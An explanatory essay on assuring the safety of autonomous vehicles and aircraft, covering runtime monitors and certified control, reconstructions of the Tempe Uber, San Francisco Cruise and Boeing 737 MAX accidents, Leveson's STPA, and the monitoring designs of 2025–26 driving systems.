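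This arrangement changes how strictly engineers have to develop each part. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, describe a typical division in which a simple monitor meets level A, the strictest in aviation, and the complex function meets only level C. This assumes that losing the function is less serious than a wrong output. They doubt that a simple monitor is enough for a learned function. Testing whether an output lies within a normal range may not show whether it is safe in the current situation, and a monitor that does more is harder to verify.

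### When the checker gets the wrong distance

The 48.9-metre rule compares the required distance with a measured one, which in most cars comes from the perception system. If that system overestimates distances by 10%, the checker starts braking when the obstacle is only 44.5 metres away. In the worst case covered by the rule, the car then hits the obstacle at 7.3 metres per second, or 26 km/h. If the perception system misses the obstacle altogether, the checker never brakes.

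ASTM's input manager can catch some errors by rejecting impossible values, such as a compass reading above 360 degrees, and by comparing sensors with one another or with earlier readings. A plausible but wrong distance or a pedestrian missing from the input is harder to detect.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that the main weakness of Simplex for self-driving cars is that its two controllers rely on the same interpretation of the sensor data. Large neural networks usually produce that interpretation, and they are more complicated and more error-prone than the controller. An assurance case for the checker would still have to show that these networks work.

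Engineers could give the checker a simpler perception system of its own. Jackson and colleagues first favoured this idea but concluded that it wouldn't work, because a monitor needs three properties:

- It must be *verifiable*, which means small and simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively.
- It must be *tolerant*, which means that it intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous.
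- It must be *sensitive*, which means that it prevents collisions across a wide range of normal conditions.

A self-driving car's monitor should be simple enough to verify, brake for real obstacles, and avoid braking needlessly. Falling snow, which reflects lidar pulses, shows how these goals conflict. A simple monitor might brake when 10% of the reflections come from nearby, but it would then miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. If the threshold were low enough to catch the motorcycle, the car might brake for snow on an empty road. A program that can tell snow from a motorcycle could avoid both errors, but it would probably be too complex to verify.

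Existing systems make different compromises. Automatic emergency brakes are usually tolerant but may act too late to prevent a collision. RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive because it uses the car's full perception system, but this also makes it unlikely to be verifiable.

### Making the controller supply the evidence

In certified control, the complex main controller submits a *certificate* with each proposed action, containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. The monitor only has to check this evidence, which is easier than collecting it, just as in Sha's example checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. If the certificate fails the check, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

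In the lidar version, the controller has to show that no obstacle lies within the car's stopping distance. Each laser reflection from further away is evidence that nothing blocked that line. The controller removes the reflections it attributes to snow and submits a selection of the rest, arranged in rows. The monitor then checks that:

1. every point is at least the stopping distance away;
2. the points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from bottom to top;
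3. no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set limit.

Suppose the horizontal gaps between points can be at most 90 centimetres. An obstacle within the stopping distance that is wider than this and tall enough to reach a row would block the laser's path to at least one point in that row. The monitor has checked that the laser got past the stopping distance at every point, so there is no such obstacle. The controller may use any method to recognise snow, including a neural network. If it removes too many points, the gaps become too wide and the certificate fails.

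The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and the software libraries it uses. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out these checks. They used an automatic prover to confirm the argument about gaps for rows of up to about 100 points. An earlier version of the paper, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, describes an 82-line monitor that also had to sort the points. Requiring the controller to deliver them in order made the monitor simpler and the proof nearly trivial.

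The monitor still relies on correct sensor readings. To stop the controller from inventing or altering points, each sensor would sign its readings with a secret code. The team didn't build this into the test car, but it measured that signing and checking 100 points takes 1.4 milliseconds with a simple method. The monitor also needs the car's stopping distance, which depends on speed. The car couldn't measure its speed accurately enough, so the monitor always used the stopping distance at top speed.

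### What happened on the test car

The team tested the lidar monitor on a one-tenth-scale car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, the controller removed the confetti from the data and the monitor accepted the certificate. They then altered the controller so that it also removed thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left gaps in the data, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The tests used the earlier version of the code, but the proof covers the later one, which the team describes as functionally equivalent.

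These demonstrations cover two situations and don't provide a failure rate. They also don't change how large an obstacle the certificate can miss. In an example setting from Chow and colleagues, the certificate rules out obstacles wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour, it rules out only those wider than 90 centimetres, which is enough to detect a car but not a motorcycle. A horizontal barrier, such as the arm at a car park exit, can fall between two rows of laser beams and go undetected. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

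A second certificate covers lane markings. The controller submits a camera image and the positions of the two lines it has found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses simple image processing to confirm that the image contains matching lines. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driving system, the monitor caught several errors, which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. On the small car, the monitor rejected every false lane the team created with extra tape.

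The monitor also rejected some lanes because it couldn't find enough evidence for them. Cars waiting at traffic lights hid the lines in some recordings, and in one recording a line had faded too much. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which the team considered too slow for a real car.

Lines that match the camera image may still not be on the road. Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking, and Chow and colleagues think this explains a video in which a Tesla almost drove into a barrier. Their geometric test rejected the false lane in an image from that video, but another reflection might pass it. They designed a third certificate, which adds lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. When they raised one strip of tape on a platform so that it looked like a lane line to the camera, the monitor rejected it.

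This third check works poorly on steep or very uneven roads. It also relies on the controller's estimate of where the ground is, which the monitor cannot test. An error in that estimate could make the monitor accept a false lane, so engineers would also have to verify the part of the controller that produces the estimate. Chow and colleagues hope to solve the problem with a further certificate.

The method requires a controller that provides evidence for its actions, of a kind people have defined in advance. A single network that turns images directly into steering commands doesn't produce such evidence, although engineers could add other software to collect it. Developers such as Waymo and NVIDIA have instead added a validation layer or a second driving system alongside the learned one.

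### Missed hazards and needless stops

Certified control reduces the risk that a bug in the controller causes a collision, but the same bug may now cause a needless stop. If the controller fails to assemble a good certificate, the monitor intervenes even when the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues accept this in general, because a car whose software has failed perhaps shouldn't continue, but they admit it is a problem when the intervention is risky.

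Needless interventions can outnumber useful ones because the checker makes so many decisions. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly orders the car to brake in one check out of a million, the car makes a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours. If the planner needs the checker only once every 1,000 hours, there will be 36 needless stops for each useful one.

Engineers could require two alarms in a row before the car brakes. If false alarms were independent, this would almost eliminate them. It would also delay braking by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels two metres. But the causes of false alarms may last for many images, as the causes of SMIRK's missed pedestrians apparently did, and then the second check adds little. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar rule for certificates, under which the monitor would accept a gap in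 the lidar points unless the gap persisted in later scans.

Braking can injure people even when the checker is right about the obstacle. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second brakes at 6 m/s², and a driver 20 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second car needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the first while travelling 9 metres per second faster. Under RSS, drivers should keep enough distance for braking that is unexpected but reasonable, so the driver behind would usually be at fault. But stopping may still not have been the safest choice, particularly if there was nothing on the road.

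### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is a suitable backup only if the system is safe once it has stopped. A car stopped on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway is not safe. For vehicles that can't stop at all, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a repeated path, such as a circle in clear airspace for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. An aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs low, and then it still has to land.

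A car's backup might keep it in its lane, as Mobileye's fallback system does, or pull it over. But to pull over, the backup has to detect where the edge of the road is, whether the space is free and whether another vehicle is approaching from behind. That requires much of the perception that the designers wanted to keep out of the part they have to verify. They could limit the car to roads where it can safely stop in its lane, or accept a backup that is much harder to prove correct.

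## Collisions and crashes that began between the parts

A backup manoeuvre can injure someone if it is based on wrong information about the surroundings. In October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. Engineers hired by the company found no hardware or software failure. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 also reported no failure. In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a sensor gave a false reading, and the flight-control software responded as its designers had specified. All three cases nearly fit the residual in Mobileye's bound, which covers crashes that happen even though every part meets its requirements.

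### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's recordings.

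Uber's perception software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". A second piece of software then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that came with the label. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

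| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
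| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator starts to steer |

The car had been travelling at about 44 mph and hit her at 39 mph. Most of the difference came from slowing for a planned right turn.

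The software detected the pedestrian in time but never predicted that she would cross the road. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. Even when it kept a label long enough to build up a history, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It had no goal to assign to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from her movement alone, but only if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

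### The missing brakes

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, although no alarm sounded when the second began. If the danger remained, the car braked up to its limits only when this would prevent the collision altogether. When it would not, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

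When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests showed that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. Removing only the one-second delay would have helped far less. If deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained.

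The Volvo also had its own automatic brake, which could detect pedestrians. In simulations Volvo ran afterwards, this brake would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of how the woman walked and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in this result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the collision on a closed course, the car also avoided a dummy or slowed significantly.

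Uber's system switched this brake off whenever it was driving. Each system could work by itself, but the two couldn't safely run together. Their radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had removed the second operator from its cars. The NTSB added that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as the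 system improves.

### Which tests would have found the faults

Some of these faults would have passed any reasonable test of the part concerned.

| Fault | Test of the part by itself | Test that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The label kept changing | Could find it, with recordings of people pushing bicycles at night | The same test |
| The path predictor discarded earlier positions | Passes if each test object keeps one label | Running the predictor on the perception software's real output |
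| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Passes, because no requirement covered it | Review of the requirements, or a staged crossing |
| The car held back braking for one second | Passes, because the software waited as designed | An emergency with an inattentive operator |
| Volvo's brake was off | Passes, because each system worked alone | Running both together, a conflict that Uber already knew about |

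Even the first fault might have looked harmless in a test of the perception software. Calling a woman with a bicycle a "bicycle" is a small mistake if the car avoids both bicycles and pedestrians. The mistake became dangerous because the path predictor relied on labels staying the same from one moment to the next. If engineers had written this requirement into a contract, testers could have measured how often the perception software broke it.

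The missing goal is a specification gap, like the ones in SMIRK's definition of a pedestrian. Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them to watch for this. By the time of the collision, its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. People in the company therefore knew about a common hazard that the software's design left out.

After the collision, Uber changed the predictor to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to include crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed deceleration to build up four times as fast, and worked with Volvo so both braking systems could run together. In Uber's simulation of the same scene, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

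### San Francisco, October 2023

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the second collision in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He drew on two reports that the taxi's operator, Cruise, had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. In his account, the empty taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian then stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal.

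The taxi's software correctly predicted that she would leave the taxi's lane in time, so the taxi kept accelerating. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't check whether two other road users might hit each other. The Nissan struck her, and she ended up in the taxi's lane.

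The taxi would have avoided her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the brake command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. By then its software was tracking her only intermittently and was reacting to an unidentified object in the road. The left front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped.

The taxi's next move depended on the type of collision. Its collision detector wrongly registered a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi began to pull over, dragging the woman it had hit about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reports that Exponent traced the decision to keep moving to three errors: the software failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

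Pulling over can be a reasonable response to a minor side impact. But the collision detector relied on tracking data from just before the impact, and the taxi's body blocked much of the lidar's view of anyone very close to it. The data was therefore worst when someone was against the bumper or under the car. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

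The taxi could have dragged her for up to 100 feet. It stopped earlier because a wheel was slipping against her legs, and software that monitored the car's movement responded by putting it into a degraded mode that brought it to a halt. This check could limit the harm without recognising a person because it used different evidence from the software that had lost track of her. The taxi still took seven seconds to come to its final stop after it began to pull over.

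The collision detector could have passed tests with well-tracked objects, and the pull-over manoeuvre could have passed tests on a clear road. Some Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the taxi to track a pedestrian through such an unusual chain of events. But without recreating that chain, testers could have placed a dummy under a stopped car and checked whether the car stayed still.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should locate everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and should briefly wait for remote staff. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, while the taxi was pulling over. Waiting would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic. San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for this, and Koopman suspects the criticism influenced the design.

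### How Cruise handled the news

Cruise's disclosure failures came after the injuries and began with a communication gap between two groups. The remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, apparently knew almost at once that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. The crisis team in San Francisco didn't receive a clear message about this until 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the collision. An early video sent to the assistance centre ended before the dragging.

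By the time Cruise met regulators that day, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging. The media received a version of the video that ended at the impact, and Cruise's first required report to the federal road safety agency didn't mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says Cruise didn't tell it either. Quinn Emanuel cited internet problems during the meeting and said Cruise didn't raise the subject.

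The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges that the undisclosed dragging was one of the stated reasons. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. Koopman thinks poor communication, more than the collision itself, was the main reason Cruise eventually had to stop operating its taxis. Better communication would have kept regulators informed but would not have prevented another taxi from making the same manoeuvre.

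### The Boeing 737 MAX

Such accidents can happen without learned components, as they did with the 737 MAX. One aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people, as Roll Call reported in *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), ordinary software that adjusts the aircraft's tail to push the nose down.

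MCAS used one sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. If the reading was falsely high, MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2021) later listed both the single sensor and the repeated commands as safety issues.

Specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions examined how the 737 MAX had been approved. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), they found that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The work had been divided in several ways that contributed to this.

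One division was between the old and new parts of the design. Under American rules, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft need not reassess the areas its changes do not affect. Many of the MAX documents were therefore revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was spread over several of them. The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately address how changes add up or affect one another.

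Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but during the project extended it to low speeds, where it became much more aggressive. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment didn't reflect that extension, so an engineer who checked the system against them would have been using an outdated description of what it did.

Boeing and the FAA also divided the approval work. The FAA at first kept responsibility for safety-critical areas, including documents on MCAS, and then delegated that responsibility to a Boeing unit that acted on the FAA's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though the review didn't regard delegation as unsafe in itself.

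An assumption about pilots connected these separate pieces of work. Following FAA guidance, Boeing's hazard assessment assumed that a pilot who feels high control forces will act immediately to reduce them, for example by re-trimming the aircraft. The assessment could therefore treat pilots as a safeguard against unwanted movements of the tail. But during certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs wasn't fully aware of what MCAS did.

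In both accidents, the crews didn't act as Boeing had assumed. They faced a heavy workload, including several alarms at once, that the certification process may not have anticipated. Boeing had recorded its assumption, but the details were in internal documents, and the FAA received only a summary of the analysis. The assumption could have protected people only if those responsible for manuals and training had known that the design relied on it and had tested it with pilots facing the same alarms.

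### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that nobody can establish it by examining the parts separately. Engineers can test a valve's reliability on a bench, but its safety depends on what flows through it, when it opens and what the operators believe about it. A part can reliably do the wrong thing. Accidents can therefore happen without any part failing, because the parts interact in a way the designers didn't foresee.

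Traditional hazard analysis often starts with broken parts and works out what their failures could cause. Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. Her method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* or STPA, has four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses to avoid, such as a death, and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. They draw the system as a set of controllers, which can be software, operators, managers or regulators. The drawing shows which commands each controller gives and what feedback it receives.
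3. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it or not to give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They look for ways in which each of these could happen. A controller may have a wrong model of the thing it controls, for example, because feedback is missing or misleading.

Applied to the three cases, the third and fourth steps lead to questions that cross the boundaries between parts.

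| Command | When it is dangerous | Question for the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: brake hard | Given too late or not at all | How does the operator learn that the software is holding back the brakes? |
| San Francisco: pull over | Given while someone is under the car | How does the car establish that nobody is there? |
| 737 MAX: push the nose down | Given when the nose isn't too high, or repeated | How can MCAS detect a false reading, and how do pilots learn that MCAS is acting? |

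An analyst can ask all of these questions without assuming that a part has failed. But the right question is easy to choose once the accident has happened. Beforehand, an analyst who works through every command in a car will produce a long list, and someone still has to think of a person under the car and take the possibility seriously. STPA also gives no failure rate, so it can't show by itself that a system meets a numerical safety target.

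Leveson's argument is less damaging to an assurance case built on contracts than to one that only collects good results for each part, because contracts state what the parts need from one another. The TaxiNet proofs, for example, connect the network's errors to the movement of the aircraft, but such proofs cover only the interactions in the model. If the engineers had modelled Uber's predictor with stable labels, or MCAS with pilots who always re-trim at once, they could have proved the model safe even though the real system was not.

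STPA also divides a system, because an analyst needs to know which controllers it has, what commands they give and what information they receive. If a single network without inspectable outputs drives a car, the analyst can still ask when braking too late would be dangerous. Finding out how late braking might happen is harder, because the network has no separate record of a pedestrian's estimated position or predicted behaviour. So Leveson's argument is a reason to examine the connections between parts, but it doesn't favour systems without parts.

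### What the parts revealed afterwards

Defenders of decomposition can reply that investigators could explain these accidents only because the systems had named parts and recorded what passed between them.

The Tempe crash supports this reply well. The recordings showed each label, each predicted path and the start of the one-second delay. Video and speed data alone would have shown investigators that the car didn't brake for a visible pedestrian, but not that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The separate records also let Uber change the predictor and the braking rules directly and then replay the scene.

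The recorded data show that the perception software switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but not why, and the NTSB says little more than that identifying objects is difficult. The evidence about the operator came from a camera facing her, which an undivided driving system could also have carried, and from the records of her streaming services.

In the San Francisco collision, the recorded side-impact judgement connects the first impact to the pull-over, which would otherwise be hard to explain. But outsiders have had to rely on what Cruise chose to release. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law at Stanford University, notes that the published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. Even the direction in which the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her is blacked out. Koopman assumes that the hidden passages don't contradict the visible ones, and he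 advises readers to expect both reports to show Cruise in the best possible light. Interface records help the public only if an independent investigator can see them, as the NTSB could in Tempe.

The 737 MAX case supports the reply least. Flight recorders preserved sensor readings and the tail's movements, so investigators could see that a false reading had led to repeated nose-down commands. But it was harder to find out how the design had been approved, because the paperwork was divided. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had to piece together the description of MCAS from several documents, and found that this made it difficult to assess whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. It recommended that the FAA refuse descriptions of a function that are scattered across documents in this way.

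Records of what passes between parts could also be useful before there is a collision or even a near miss. Uber's cars recorded their surroundings on every drive, and their operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Engineers could have searched the recordings for objects whose labels kept changing and compared each predicted path with the path the object took.

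## Driving systems of 2025 and 2026: one network, several parts or two parallel systems

Investigators could read the labels and predicted paths in Uber's recordings because Uber's engineers had decided what the perception software would pass to the path predictor. In many driving systems of 2025 and 2026, much of what one stage passes to the next is learned in training instead. Tesla and the British company Wayve say they use a single network from sensors to driving decisions. Waymo and General Motors (GM) describe systems with parts that engineers can inspect but train together, and NVIDIA runs a learned system and a conventional one in parallel. All of these companies use the term "end-to-end" for some part of their work, in one or both of its two meanings.

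### Joint training and missing parts

In one sense, "end-to-end" describes how a system learns. During training, software compares a network's output with the desired one, then works backwards to adjust the weights that contributed to the error. In end-to-end training, these corrections pass through the whole system. If the planner brakes too late because the perception network described a cyclist poorly, the correction changes how the perception network describes cyclists. A perception network trained separately learns only to match human labels, so the planner's mistakes don't change it.

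In the other sense, "end-to-end" means a single network without inspectable intermediate outputs. A system can be end-to-end in the first sense only. In *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says that end-to-end training works with separate modules, and that the industry has reached no consensus on whether a system should be one component. The car-parts supplier Bosch also keeps separate blocks for perception, sensor fusion and planning. Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that Bosch's engineers can train these blocks together.

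Joint training shortens the time that test results for a single part stay valid. Mathias Pillin, Bosch Mobility's chief technology officer, considers it an advantage that the interfaces between the blocks adapt during training. The eye-scan engineers could retrain one network alone because the map's labels kept their meaning. If training can change what an interface means, a retrained perception block may no longer work with the old planner. Engineers can hold one block fixed while training the other, but then they lose some of the benefit of training them together.

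### Waymo's three networks

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a driving model with three main parts:

- A *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and reacts quickly.
- A *vision-language model*, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire, for example, the lane beside it may be clear, but this model can signal that the car should take another route.
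- A *world decoder* uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a trajectory, the path the car will follow.

The parts exchange information as *embeddings* and structured outputs. Embeddings are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, and they can carry details that nobody defined in advance. Structured outputs describe things such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road in a form people can read. Waymo uses these outputs to check the car's decisions on the road, run simulations and evaluate driving.

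The structured outputs allow some tests that engineers couldn't run on a single network without them. For example, Understanding AI points out that engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the encoder found every object.

The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller networks with the same structure to imitate it. In the car, a separate *validation layer* checks each trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that this layer applies physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

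### How independent the validation layer is

Waymo calls the layer independent and "AI-based", and says it uses reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The checker in a Simplex system can be trusted because it is simple enough to prove correct, but a learned checker needs its own evidence that it works.

The layer also seems to use information from the model it checks. Waymo says that the world decoder produces "signals for trajectory validation" and that the structured outputs support safety checks while the car is driving. This need not be a weakness, because in certified control the main controller also supplies the evidence, and the monitor can test it against sensor readings. Waymo doesn't explain in its descriptions of the layer whether the layer can test the model's information this way.

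The difference could be large. Suppose the driving model proposes a dangerous trajectory once every 100,000 miles and the layer catches 99% of them. One dangerous trajectory then gets through every 10 million miles. Now suppose that one in ten of these proposals happens because the encoder missed an object, and that the layer relies on the encoder and never catches them. The share that gets through is

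0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

or one every 920,000 miles, about eleven times as many. Engineers could estimate the real figure by deleting pedestrians from the encoder's output in simulation and counting how often the layer still stops the car. Outsiders would need the results of such a test to judge the layer's independence.

A similar problem arises before the car reaches the road. Waymo tests its driving model in a simulator and uses a *critic*, another learned system, to find bad driving in real and simulated drives. Waymo says that without a good critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driving model, simulator and critic from the same foundation model. If that model doesn't recognise some kind of object, the critic may fail to flag a car that passes too close to one. Waymo adapts the three to different tasks, which may remove some of their shared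 mistakes. Reports from outside the company, such as those from police or schools, are more independent.

### GM's guardrails and NVIDIA's second system

GM, which owned Cruise, has described a design much like Waymo's. As Agarwal (2026) explains in *Compound AI*, the encoders feed a decoder that produces readable maps and tracks of moving objects. The part that generates trajectories receives these outputs and the embeddings. "Guardrails" then check the trajectory for physical limits, drivable space and safety margins.

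GM also uses the readable outputs during training, to penalise trajectories that hit something or cross a boundary. This links perception to planning and could hide errors. If the decoder leaves out a kind of object, training may not penalise the planner for driving into it, and the guardrails may not stop the car either. GM plans to base all its products on this one system, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars. Engineers could then reuse improvements and test results, but a fault in the shared part could affect every product.

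NVIDIA separates the systems more fully. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a learned end-to-end system does the main driving, while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel as a backup and sets limits. NVIDIA describes this stack as a safety-certified perception and planning system. Because the stack has its own perception software, it can detect a pedestrian that the learned system misses. But glare or fog could affect both systems if they use the same sensors.

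Running two systems also requires a rule for settling disagreements. If the classical stack can always overrule the learned one, its false alarms will stop the car even in the unusual scenes that NVIDIA wants the learned system to handle. Mobileye uses majority votes to reduce this problem, but two systems can't form a majority when they disagree.

Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, cites several certificates for NVIDIA's cybersecurity process, its operating system and its handling of safety requirements for complex electronics. Kani also cites an award from Euro NCAP, an independent body that tests new cars, which gave the CLA the best overall score of 49 models in 2025. Euro NCAP rates crash protection and functions such as emergency braking. These results support trust in the car and in parts of its computer system, but they don't measure how often the learned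 and classical systems make the same mistake.

The CLA also relies on its driver. NVIDIA sells the system as "Level 2++", and at Level 2 a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. A driver can be a weak safeguard, as the Uber crash in Tempe showed.

### The case for a single network

The main argument against fixed interfaces is that they discard information. A programmer might design one to record a vehicle's type, speed and turn signal, but not whether its front wheels have started to turn. A planner that receives only this record can't use the missing detail, however well engineers train it. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo's encoder therefore learns how to describe each object, perhaps including details such as the position of a pedestrian's head and arms.

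A system with many small parts is also hard to maintain. Early systems had one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to read traffic lights. Waymo calls this "modular spaghetti" and says it became unmaintainable at scale. Ten modules can have up to 45 pairwise interfaces, and each interface depends on assumptions that a change to either module could break. Waymo has moved to fewer, larger models for this reason, although it still divides the system.

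Tesla and Wayve argue for a single network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, says the company's earlier modular system was much easier to debug, but that human values were hard to put into code. A programmer would have to specify, for example, how much discomfort to passengers is acceptable when a sudden swerve gives a cyclist more room. A network can learn such judgements from examples. Wayve argues that its single network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions.

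A single network can also be cheaper to develop. Koopman told Yoshida that companies need fewer people to label objects and fewer programmers to connect modules. He thinks this makes end-to-end learning very useful for getting the first 90% of a robotaxi's driving to work, but also "dangerous for safety". Mauricio Muñoz of the research organisation AI Sweden adds that finding the cause of an error becomes nearly impossible.

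*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that a single network could eventually drive more safely than people. A network that only imitates human drivers also learns their bad habits. In a second round of training, engineers can reward it for avoiding collisions and other risks in rare situations. The paper doesn't measure the gain, and it acknowledges that poorly chosen rewards or unrealistic simulations could limit it. This method, reinforcement learning, also works for divided systems. Waymo already uses it in simulation to train its driving model.

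Waymo has tried a single network too. Its research prototype EMMA, built on Gemini, turned camera images directly into trajectories and other outputs, but its spatial reasoning was poor and it needed too much computing power. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios notes that the standards Waymo promotes also favour Waymo itself, given its long head start.

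Wayve and Tesla have an interest in the opposite conclusion. The newsletter Understanding AI suspects that they play down the separate parts of their systems because investors like the idea of a single network. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", which the company has not explained in detail.

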